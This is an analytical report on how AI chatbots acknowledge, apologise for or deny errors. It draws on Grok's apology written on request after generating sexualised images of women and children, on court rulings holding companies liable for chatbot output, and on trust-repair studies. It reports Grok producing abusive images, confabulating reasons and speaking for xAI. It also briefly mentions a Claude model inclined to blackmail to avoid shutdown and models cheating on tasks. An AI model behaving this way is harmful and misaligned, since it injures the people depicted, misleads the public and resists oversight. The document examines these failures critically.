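A model can still put a statement in the wrong category under this rule. The real agent presented its claim that a rollback was impossible as a fact, although it had no document to support it. Sorting statements by how confident the model sounds would not have caught this, so the deployer should require a source for each one. If the model can't cite a log entry or a document, it has to present the statement as an inference or leave it out.

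"I cannot know" could also become an easy way to avoid awkward questions. A model should say it only after checking the information it can access, and should name whoever has the answer. Deployers can help by giving the model its own logs and a dated record of changes to its instructions, though they can't do much to help it know its hidden states. A model also shouldn't promise what its company will do next; Grok did this when it promised to fix its safeguards.

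An honest answer on X is often short. In August 2025, Grok could have written, "X suspended this account earlier today. I don't have access to the reason, so please ask X."

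## Whether an AI can apologise, and who has to answer

### An apology written to order

Grok promised to fix its safeguards during a scandal much worse than its brief suspension. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in the thread. On 28 December, at a user's request, it produced an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. Parker Molloy describes what followed in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, published in The Present Age. She quotes Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, who tested Grok with a photograph from her own First Communion and found that it altered that too.

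The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature. Not all of them were sexualised. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

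After the image of the two girls, a user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Mike Masnick reproduces the note in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*. In it, which began "Dear Community", Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, called it "a failure in safeguards" and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology". Grok replied, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off", and signed it "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish Star Wars character.

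Many news outlets reported the first note as an admission. Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok had apologised, and User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists The Hill, The Guardian and local NBC and CBS stations among those that did the same. Reuters based *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) on other replies, in which Grok wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Reuters later changed the headline and added more reporting.

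The company itself was far less forthcoming. It did not respond to Bloomberg Law for *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), and it answered an email from Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies". By 6 January, X's safety account had said that the platform removes illegal material and suspends accounts. According to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, the account also repeated Musk's warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. The warning put the blame on users and did not mention the company that had given them the tool.

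In July 2025, xAI used Grok's profile to apologise for the chatbot's antisemitic posts. Six months later, Grok posted an apology on the same profile because a member of the public had told it to. Reporters should have checked the prompt, but xAI had made the apology easier to mistake for a company statement by using one account for both its own statements and Grok's.

Grok's claim about urgent fixes may have been roughly true. Lawyers for X and xAI later told a Dutch court that the company had strengthened its safeguards for minors on or around 4 January. But there is no sign that Grok had any information about such work. Five days after the apology, Wired reporters watched Grok publish at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

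### What an apology requires

In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman described a person who apologises as splitting into two parts, one that did wrong and one that sides with the broken rule and condemns the first. In its fullest form, an apology also includes embarrassment, a promise to follow the rule in future and an offer to make amends.

Nicholas Tavuchis, another sociologist, argued in *Mea Culpa* (1991) that sorrow is central to a personal apology. The person apologising has to feel it and express it to the person they wronged, without making excuses. Tavuchis thought apologies by organisations serve mainly to put the wrong on the public record, so the speaker's authority to represent the organisation matters more than what the speaker feels.

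The philosopher Nick Smith gives the most demanding account of apology in *I Was Wrong* (2008). His "categorical apology" has about a dozen elements, including an agreed factual record, acceptance of blame by someone with the standing to accept it, and respect for the victim as a person to whom the offender owes an answer. Smith offers this as an ideal that most apologies don't meet. He thinks it is more useful to ask which of these elements an apology provides than to argue about whether it is really an apology.

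The three accounts overlap on five conditions:

| Condition | What it mainly depends on | What Grok's note offered |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the facts | Access to the record | The date and a description of one image |
| Accepting blame | Treating the act as one's own wrong | "I generated and shared" it, but also the user's prompt and "a failure in safeguards" |
| Regret | Feeling | "I deeply regret" |
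| Commitment to change | Power over future behaviour | A review by xAI |
| Redress | Power and money | Nothing |

A chatbot that can read its own posts could meet the first condition. Grok's note described the single incident accurately, but elsewhere Grok wrote of "isolated cases", even though the Centre's estimate works out at more than 2,000 images a day that appear to show children.

Whether a model can accept blame is a harder question. In the full sense, a person deserves blame if they understood a rule and could have followed it, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model could ever meet those conditions. In a weaker sense, a model can accept blame by identifying the output as its own, calling it wrong and offering no excuse. It still can't accept xAI's share, because the company chose to release the feature, and by Smith's standard only someone who can answer for that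 choice has the standing to accept blame for it.

Regret is the only part of an apology that depends wholly on feeling. There is no agreed test for whether a language model feels anything, so when a chatbot writes "I deeply regret", neither it nor its readers can check the claim.

Chatbots mostly lack the power to keep a commitment to change. A model's promise binds, at most, the instance that makes it. Chatbots can offer even less redress. With the right tools, a bot might delete a picture or direct a victim to a complaints form, but it has no money to pay compensation and can't recall copies that people have saved.

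Grok's note was also addressed to the wrong people. A bystander asked for it, and Grok wrote it to a "community" and included nothing for the two girls or their families.

Even if Grok had felt remorse on 1 January, the next instance would still have generated an undressed image of the next woman, and the victims would have been no better off. A manager at xAI who felt nothing but switched off the feature, removed the pictures and compensated the people in them would have helped them far more. So whether Grok is sentient matters less than both sides of that argument tend to assume. People already accept apologies from companies and governments, which have no feelings, provided that someone with authority makes them and acts on them.

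### The case against letting a chatbot apologise

Masnick's best argument is that Grok's apology was almost no evidence that xAI had admitted fault. Grok wrote it because a user asked for it, and would have done so whether xAI was horrified or indifferent. It wrote the opposite just as readily.

He goes further and argues that a language model never admits to anything, but this doesn't follow. A ghostwriter could also write a grovelling letter and a defiant one on the same afternoon. We would conclude that neither letter was the ghostwriter's own apology, not that ghostwriters can't apologise. If a chatbot acknowledged the same facts to everyone, including people who wanted it to deny them, and refused to sign a defiant version, its acknowledgement would at least be some evidence of how it tends to behave. Yang and Jia's belief scores also suggest that some retractions are less arbitrary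 than Grok's note.

Molloy's main objection is that a headline beginning "Grok says" leads readers to believe that somebody at xAI has identified the problem and is dealing with it, when the company's only communication was an automated insult. She argues that reporters should have led with that insult, with a headline such as "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Kyle Orland of Ars Technica likewise objected to treating Grok as its own spokesman, because this lets the people who built it avoid answering.

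Molloy also argues that Grok can't apologise because it isn't sentient, but her point about the company doesn't depend on that. Even a conscious Grok would be the wrong one to ask about xAI's plans, much as a shop assistant would be the wrong person to ask about a recall that head office hasn't announced.

It is less clear how much the headlines protected xAI. Chan reports that by 6 January officials in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and the European Union had directed demands or investigations at X, and that India had given it 72 hours to act. None seems to have been satisfied with Grok's regrets. Ordinary readers may have been easier to mislead, and experiments on how people receive an AI's apology could partly test this.

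### Ownership without remorse

Someone could accept almost all of this and still think a model can own a mistake in a functional sense. Anthropic, for example, asks its Claude models in their constitution to take ownership of their mistakes. On this view, ownership is a pattern of behaviour, so nobody has to settle what the model feels. The model identifies the output as its own, judges it by the standard it applies to everyone else, doesn't look for somebody to blame, and does what it can to limit the damage.

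Forbidding a model to write "I was wrong" can be worse than allowing it, because the model will probably write "an error occurred" instead, the kind of phrase companies use to avoid responsibility. An admission of fault is also useful because researchers can test it. After a model has admitted that complying with a request was wrong, they can repeat the request and see whether it complies again.

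Grok fails this test badly, since it continued to produce the pictures it had apologised for. The January case is therefore poor evidence against functional ownership. If anything, supporters of the idea have more reason than Masnick to object to the note, because by their standard it was a fake apology, while he regards it as generated text that could be neither sincere nor insincere.

The functional view's weakness is that its vocabulary implies too much. When people take ownership of a mistake, they usually stand to lose something. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* quotes a user who told Grok that apologising is easy for code that "can't meaningfully face consequences". Improved behaviour partly answers this objection, because victims care about whether the harm stops, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm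 already done.

### Correcting the record without speaking for the company

A more modest position between these two is that a model should correct the record about its own output but never speak for its company. This leaves each job to whoever has the information and power to do it. Grok could have confirmed that it had posted the image and said that it should have refused. It should not have announced a review by xAI, and it could only guess that "a failure in safeguards" was the cause. Writing "we've identified lapses" was worse, because the "we" made a chatbot's guess look like a team's findings.

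If a user asks for an apology as a writing exercise, the model can label the text as a draft written on request. But it would be better to decline if a scandal is ongoing and the model is replying from an account that journalists treat as official, because a screenshot might leave out the label.

A company might like having a candid, polite model reply to thousands of complaints while nobody in charge answers any of them. The model should therefore tell people that its reply isn't the company's response and, where possible, how to reach someone who can give one. If the company has no such person, the model should say that too.

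This middle position seems the best of the three, as long as developers judge the model's part by its later behaviour, not just its admissions. It leaves most of the work to the company, so it matters whether anyone can force the company to do it.

### Companies that tried to blame the chatbot

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer made clear.

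Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. But the airline refused the refund Moffatt asked for, so it had accepted the facts and started on reform without offering redress.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes "separate legal entity" as the airline's own argument, but the phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers found that the chatbot was simply part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken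 reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

Higher German courts have since reached similar conclusions in cases with more at stake. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, heard a case about Grok's account on X, which had told a user that Campact, a German campaign organisation, received a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied taking any state money, and xAI gave the court nothing to support the claim. The court held that xAI, as operator of the account, had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them there, even though an AI wrote them. The court reasoned that users would give the posts particular weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

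After the ruling, heise online asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, and Grok correctly answered that they do not (*LG Hamburg*). It mentioned that misinformation was circulating, but not that it had spread some. It confirmed the court order only when asked about it, adding, "I respect applicable law and adjust my responses accordingly." This reads like an undertaking to the court, but the order bound xAI, which faced a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

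Molloy and the Hamburg court can both be right. Molloy insists that a chatbot's text is not a corporate statement, while the court held the company responsible for the text as if it were one. Readers shouldn't believe a post from Grok about what xAI is doing, because Grok may have posted it without anyone at xAI knowing. But if the post is false, xAI should still answer for the damage, because it chose to publish whatever Grok writes. Otherwise, as Schneier and Sanders argue, a company could honour its chatbot's statements only when they suited it. Businesses would also have a reason to replace staff with software to escape liability.

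In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, applied much the same reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had associated two publishers with subscription traps and fraud. The main source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become acceptable just because a reader could disprove it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be of little use. It also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the accusation. Google says it will appeal, according to ASIS International.

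The case also shows how a company can fail to answer a challenge without denying anything. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, its summary still made similar accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

### When the company wins

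American courts have been less willing to make companies pay. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with a federal lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Benesch, the court found no negligence, after an expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes also counted in the company's favour.

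This differs from Munich, where the possibility of checking didn't help Google. The claims also differed. The German claimants wanted the companies to stop, and under German law they could get such an order without proving fault. Walters wanted damages for defamation, which required fault. OpenAI won because the judge thought the company had been careful enough, not because ChatGPT was responsible for its own words.

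A later American case may go further. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a suit against Google over false claims by its chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck also alleges, based on the chatbot's own statements, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because the model might be able to "review and understand its own programming".

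That theory greatly overestimates what a model can know about itself. Bard could not have learned Google's intentions through introspection, just as Grok could not have learned why X had suspended it. The judge hasn't accepted the theory, and courts usually give claimants the benefit of the doubt at this stage. Still, it is worrying for anyone who wants candid chatbots, because if lawyers can use a model's guesses about its developer as confessions, developers will have a strong reason to train models to admit nothing. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a model's statements about its own output as leads to check against the logs, and giving almost no weight to its claims about the company's motives.

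### How much blame belongs to users

Musk was right that the people who asked Grok for these pictures deserve blame. When Grok undressed a stranger's child in a picture, a user had chosen her and typed the request. Masnick, a critic of Musk, also thinks that users who made such requests in public were taking a serious legal risk.

The company shares the blame with users. It launched the feature, let Grok post the results from its own account and decided how readily Grok would refuse. It also had the power to stop, as X showed when it limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and announced technical measures on 14 January against editing real people into revealing clothing.

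OLG Hamm, a higher regional court in Germany, held that a cosmetic clinic's chatbot was a tool and not a third party. The chatbot had falsely told visitors that the clinic's two celebrity doctors were qualified specialists. The clinic argued that the bot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace the cause of a particular answer. But after a consumer group complained, the clinic quickly had the bot reprogrammed so that it could no longer make the claim. The court took this as proof that the clinic had control all along.

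The visitor's questions in this case were neutral, so the court didn't have to decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question. That matters for Grok. A company has a very poor excuse if a single plain request produces the harmful output, as it did with the pictures, and a better one if someone spends an hour tricking its bot.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 California law, AB 316, which prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the fault, so a company could still argue that its users were partly at fault.

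### A promise with a penalty attached

The clinic lost even though it switched the bot off immediately, fixed it and admitted the false answers, calling them a regrettable technical slip. The consumer group had asked it to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims ever appeared again, and it refused. OLG Hamm held that the risk of repetition remained without a signed undertaking. The court in Munich took the same view of Google, whose summaries had changed by the time of the judgment but might change back. The Hamm ruling isn't final either, because the court allowed an appeal.

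This requirement gives the philosophers' "commitment to change" a practical form. A promise to do better is more believable if the speaker would lose something by breaking it. xAI can make that kind of promise, but Grok can't, because it has nothing to lose.

A Dutch court imposed such a cost in the Grok case. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court (2026) to prohibit xAI from generating undressed images of people without their consent and sexual images of children, with penalty payments for each failure to comply. The companies replied that they shared these aims and had already taken effective measures. In March, their lawyers had written that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still allowed such material. Within days, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, with no check on whether he had consented.

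The court also noticed that the companies claimed to have made abusive images of children impossible while arguing that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. On 26 March it granted the orders. They required xAI to confirm in writing that it had complied and to explain how, something Grok's note had only imitated.

Legislators could still create a version of the "separate legal entity" that Rivers found remarkable. In July 2026, Delaware officials presented a plan for a new type of company that would give legal personality to firms run autonomously by AI. A victim could then sue the AI-run firm directly, but this would be an improvement only if the firm had money or insurance. If its owners could leave it with neither, they could lawfully avoid responsibility for the chatbot's output, and the victim would receive an apology but no compensation.

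## How people react to an AI's apology, excuse or denial

An apology may change how people see a machine even if it does nothing for the victim. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade with robots, voice assistants and customer service chatbots. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 papers from 2020 to 2023, 66 of which reported research with human participants. The most commonly measured outcome was whether people trusted the machine again. Apologies often helped, but the results varied a lot between settings, and few experiments involved anything morally serious.

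### Taking the blame or passing it on

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) had 37 people, mostly young women, shop with five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant mixed up two things with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. It corrected the order when the participant objected, then responded in one of five ways. Participants rated how likeable each assistant was on a five-point scale.

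| Response after fixing the order | Likeability |
|---|---|
| Serious apology, takes the blame | 4.26 |
| No apology | 3.81 |
| Joking apology, takes the blame | 3.68 |
| Serious apology, blames its engineers | 3.60 |
| Joking apology, blames its engineers | 3.49 |

The first assistant scored significantly higher than each of the others. The type of response explained 17.5% of the variation in likeability that remained after allowing for differences between participants, a large effect by the usual convention. But people were more willing to use the assistant that didn't apologise again (3.81) than the one that apologised seriously and blamed its engineers (3.24).

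Every assistant in the experiment fixed its mistake, so the ratings don't measure how people react to an apology when the error remains. The assistant also had no evidence when it said its engineers "must have made an error" in an update. When a chatbot posts something harmful, its engineers are often partly at fault, as xAI's were in July 2025. If Grok had taken all the blame for those posts, people might have liked it more, but its account would have been less accurate.

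Harland and colleagues describe two studies of robots that blamed the user. In one, people disliked this. In the other, it did little to repair trust but made people less likely to follow the robot when they shouldn't. Who should take the blame may also depend on how human the machine seems. In experiments by Kim and Song, human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming something external.

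People usually react badly to denial. In an experiment covered by the review, Kraus and colleagues (2023) compared denial with several kinds of apology, and denial scored lowest for likeability, acceptance and intention to use the system. They also varied the explanation given with the apology. "Something went wrong" was no better than no explanation, and "I was confused for a moment" was worse. Only a technical explanation, "my sensor information was unclear", improved the ratings.

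People seem to want explanations from chatbots based on language models too. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology in a study with 162 participants. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a scripted or purely empathic one, though they sometimes preferred the empathic one when the error involved bias. All three were apologies, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been just as happy with a plain correction.

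These preferences are a problem because chatbots confabulate explanations. People rating an apology can't mark it down for a false explanation unless they know it is false, so Grok's story to AFP about censorship might well have scored higher than "I don't have access to the reason".

### Incompetence and dishonesty

Research on trust between people suggests that the best response to a failure depends on whether people see it as a failure of competence (a lack of skill or knowledge) or of integrity (a lack of principle). *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) argues that people judge the two differently. They accept that a skilled person can have a bad day, so they conclude little from one poor performance. But they assume that an honest person would never embezzle, so a single theft is enough for them to judge someone dishonest.

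An apology confirms guilt and signals that the offender will do better. After a competence failure, the admission should do little damage and people can believe the offender will improve. Denial should work better after an integrity failure, because admitting guilt is then very damaging and later good behaviour doesn't prove much.

To test this, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to act as managers hiring an accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter raised an allegation that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version she was said not to have known the rules, and in the other to have done it deliberately. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

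The prediction held for three of the five measures. The match between failure and response explained about 19% of the variation in how honest she seemed, but only about 4% in willingness to hire her and 2% in the responsibilities participants would give her. It had no significant effect on her perceived competence or on participants' general willingness to take a risk on her.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. A guilty applicant generally did better if she had apologised. However, if the offence was deliberate, lying about it barely lowered her ratings on most measures, including perceived integrity. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers give people stronger incentives to be honest.

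Experiments with robots don't support the idea that a chatbot can best protect its company's reputation by denying anything that looks deliberate. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a robot called Echo, which promised not to immobilise their spaceship and then did. Echo exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

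Participants could later immobilise Echo in return, although this earned them 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other option. They were significantly more likely to retaliate if Echo had celebrated and then denied what it had done.

The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues' applicant was accused on hearsay, so her denial might have been true, but Echo's opponents had just seen it break its promise. When a bot denies a harmful post, the post is usually still in the thread or in a screenshot. A false denial may do better when the proof arrives later, as it did in the second hiring experiment.

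Other robot studies also provide evidence against denial. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and found compensation the most effective. A chatbot's victims would have to get compensation from the company.

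Refusing to comment has the drawbacks of both denial and apology. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that people who neither confirm nor deny an accusation leave the suspicion of guilt in place, as an apology does, but offer no prospect of improvement. A chatbot that writes "I posted that and it was false, but I can't tell you why" isn't refusing to comment, because it has confirmed that it posted something false.

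### Which kind of failure is a harmful post?

The applicant had filed the same incorrect tax return in both versions of the hiring experiment, and only her alleged motive differed. People confronting a chatbot often have to guess at the motive too.

Grok's errors about Gaza, such as misidentifying a photograph, favoured one side in a bitter argument, so some users could reasonably suspect bias rather than incompetence. Grok made this suspicion worse by replying "I do not spread fake news", as if users had accused it of lying rather than of making a mistake.

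When Grok later called its praise for Hitler "a bug", it presented the posts as a competence failure, the kind for which apologies work best. Few people would see them that way. The description was partly fair, since xAI said it had restored the faulty instructions by accident, but somebody had originally chosen to write them. The undressed pictures are more clearly not a competence failure, because Grok competently did what users asked. Calling them "a failure in safeguards" understates the company's responsibility, since it decided to offer the feature.

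A single post can involve a competence failure by the model and an integrity failure by the company. An apology that mentions only the model's failure may restore trust in both the model and the company.

It is also unclear whether people accept a moral confession from a machine. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment by Rogers and colleagues (2023) in which a car's voice assistant lied about police ahead to make the driver slow down in an emergency. An apology that admitted the moral wrong restored the least trust, and saying nothing restored the most. The researchers suggest that people hadn't thought of the assistant as capable of moral choice until it confessed. However, participants learned about the lie from the confession. People who object to a chatbot's post already know what it did, so a confession may damage their trust less.

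### Apologising and then doing it again

Apologies work less well once a machine keeps failing. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored trust, as the World Economic Forum (2023) reports. The participants may have judged well, since they had watched the robot fail repeatedly and it had given them no reason to expect better.

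Promises are especially risky. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot lost more trust when it broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. Harland and colleagues also review an experiment by Albayram and colleagues in which "I promise to do better next time" raised trust at first, but trust fell sharply when the machine failed to improve. "I cannot do better than this" produced no such rise, but participants found it more believable and were much less frustrated.

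Grok's promise to fix its safeguards failed in the same way. Current models often apologise while maintaining the disputed claim in the same reply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. Almost a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 58.7% of those still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without one. On these figures, an apology raises the likelihood that a challenged model has given up its claim only from 35% to 41%.

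Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. When a model apologizes but keeps its claim, the apology makes a correct answer look like a mistake. If the claim is wrong, the user gets an apology but no correction.

The wording of an apology is also a poor predictor of what a model will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied language models that could apologise and pay compensation between rounds of a cooperation game. In two of the exchanges it reproduces, a Mistral model sent identical messages of regret, one with a payment of 3 and one with no payment. Across models, neither friendly language nor payment reliably led to cooperation, so the study recommends judging an apology by the behaviour that follows.

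### Readers who were not part of the exchange

None of these experiments recreates a public thread, where most readers neither suffered the harm nor complained about it. Harland and colleagues' framework for an AI apology includes an offender, an offence, a recipient, an interaction and an outcome, but no audience. One study they review compared a social media exchange with a chatbot on a company's website. People valued emotional language more on social media and formality more on the website, but the study concerned a customer with a complaint, not other people reading the exchange.

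The hiring experiments are closer to the situation of someone reading a public thread, since the participants had suffered no harm and watched a recording of somebody else's conversation. They tolerated a false denial, so readers of public threads may too. But the participants had to decide whether to hire the applicant, while someone scrolling through X may only want to know whether a photograph is from Gaza. That reader could also mistake "sorry" for a retraction. This matters less for the person who complained, who can ask the bot again.

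Researchers could test fairly cheaply how a bot's reply affects what readers believe. They could show people a thread containing a false post by the bot, proof that it is false and one of several replies from the bot. They could then ask what readers believe about the original claim and whether they would believe the bot's next post. Some threads should instead contain a correct post and a mistaken challenge, to test whether a reply style also undermines belief in true posts.

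### Trust that the machine deserves

In 2015, Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after it had performed badly. According to Harland and colleagues, people were more likely to follow the robot if it delayed its apology than if it apologised straight after the mistake. The delayed apology worked almost as well as a record of performing consistently well. By the usual measure it was an excellent apology, but it persuaded people to rely on a bad guide when their safety depended on it.

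Measuring whether an apology restores trust can be misleading, because users may have trusted the AI too much to begin with. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers about news photographs are right. Users believe 80% of them until it makes an embarrassing mistake, after which they believe 50%. An apology brings them back to 80%. A study of trust repair would record a complete recovery, but users have gone from 10 percentage points too sceptical to 20 points too trusting.

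An apology that restores trust can still be good for users. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, restoring users' trust to 80% would help them, because people can overreact to a single error. Trust should also recover if the developer has really fixed the fault. Researchers can only tell whether an apology helped by comparing people's trust with the machine's accuracy.

Of the measures Harland and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Jensen and Khan (2022), made this comparison. Their machine warned some participants that poor image quality might further reduce its accuracy. The warning made the machine seem more honest, and people's reliance matched its ability slightly better, though the improvement was only marginally significant. Yet most people who received the warning expected the machine to improve, so researchers also need to check what people understood.

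A good response to a challenge should help people tell which answers to doubt, as well as match their overall trust to the AI's accuracy. Suppose the photograph chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. Someone who believes 60 at random will, on average, accept 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Someone else might also believe 60, but accept 50 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. Both have the right overall level of trust, but the second person is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this ability by asking people to judge a mixture of true and false posts after they see the response.

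Users could be more satisfied with a worse reply. If Grok had admitted its two errors over Gaza and told people to check its captions with the news agencies, some users would have found this less satisfying than a warm apology and a promise to improve. But it would have been the better reply if it had stopped them from believing the next wrong caption and they had still trusted Grok about things it gets right.

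## What an honest acknowledgement says and what it must repair

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, including when the models have made a mistake. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses the text in training. Anthropic calls it a living document and promises to keep the current version on its website. This report discusses the January 2026 version.

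### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Under the heading "Flaws and mistakes", Askell and colleagues ask Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes, and try to learn and grow as an "ethically mature adult" would. They add that this doesn't require "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Part of their reason is that people who worry about failing tend to act worse than people who are confident and open to reasons, because "fear distorts judgment". A model that adopted human fears of failure might act on something like dread.

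If this is right, a model that treats a public accusation as a threat can escape the threat by denying everything or by grovelling, without checking whether the accusation is true.

The argument relies mostly on an analogy with people, but there is some evidence from models. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in a Claude model that correspond to emotions. When they artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model became more likely to try blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely to cheat on tasks. The researchers didn't accuse the model of an error in either experiment, so the results support the general idea but not its application to apologies.

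Askell and colleagues also worry about narrow rules. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about people's needs. A rule to apologise whenever someone complains could similarly teach the model that its job is to calm critics down.

The request to "learn and grow" is harder to follow in a public thread. Askell and colleagues note that Claude can lack persistent memory, so a model that tells an angry user "I've learned from this" is stating its developer's hope as fact.

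OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies less on character. In versions published in 2025, OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about what they know, how confident they are and what they have done, especially anything users wouldn't expect. It also asks them not to be sycophantic and to keep factual answers the same however a user phrases the question. These requests are easier to check than psychological security because anyone with the logs can compare what a model did with what it disclosed.

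xAI's line telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok" doesn't ask it to correct an old post.

OpenAI's rule is mainly about honesty towards the user. When a bot defames someone in public, the person harmed usually isn't the user and may not know about the post. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties. Their passage on mistakes describes a good attitude to error, but it doesn't cover what to tell those third parties.

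### Does "psychological security" humanise a product?

*Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues for the Integrity Institute, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Anthropic blurs who is responsible for a product by describing it in terms that suit a person. Askell and colleagues compare Claude with experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment. But we trust professionals partly because they can lose their licence, their job or a lawsuit, and Claude can't. When something goes wrong, people may come to see it as something Claude "decided" rather than something done by a system Anthropic built and deployed.

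Wimmer and colleagues' second objection is about safety. Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction, but also to feel free to "rebuff attempts to manipulate, destabilize, or minimize its sense of self". Wimmer and colleagues think a model with a protected self has more reason to resist correction.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to the second objection. Askell and colleagues rank support for human oversight above Claude's other values, even when Claude is confident that it is right. The line about rebuffing people concerns role-play, persistent pressure and psychological tactics. They use the human vocabulary because Claude learned from human text and will probably reason in human concepts anyway.

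This doesn't settle how Claude should treat the public, who aren't part of Anthropic's oversight. Someone who says "You're a liar, and they built you to lie" may be trying to destabilise a model, and may also have correctly spotted a false post. The model has to answer the factual part whatever it makes of the rest, because using security as a reason to ignore it would be a more polite version of "Don't stand down".

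Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the emotion research isn't independent evidence that Claude has emotions. Anthropic trained the model on text describing it in human terms and then found human-like patterns inside it. That is a good reason not to infer feelings from the experiments, but the practical argument still holds. If training can produce a fear-like pattern that makes a model behave worse, developers should avoid producing it.

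The objection about accountability is stronger. A model that calmly admits its mistakes does not give an injured person someone to sue or a way to get a post removed. The company should provide both, and it could do so whether or not its model is psychologically secure.

### The parts of an acknowledgement

A bot that has checked a complaint and found that its post was wrong should include the following in its reply:

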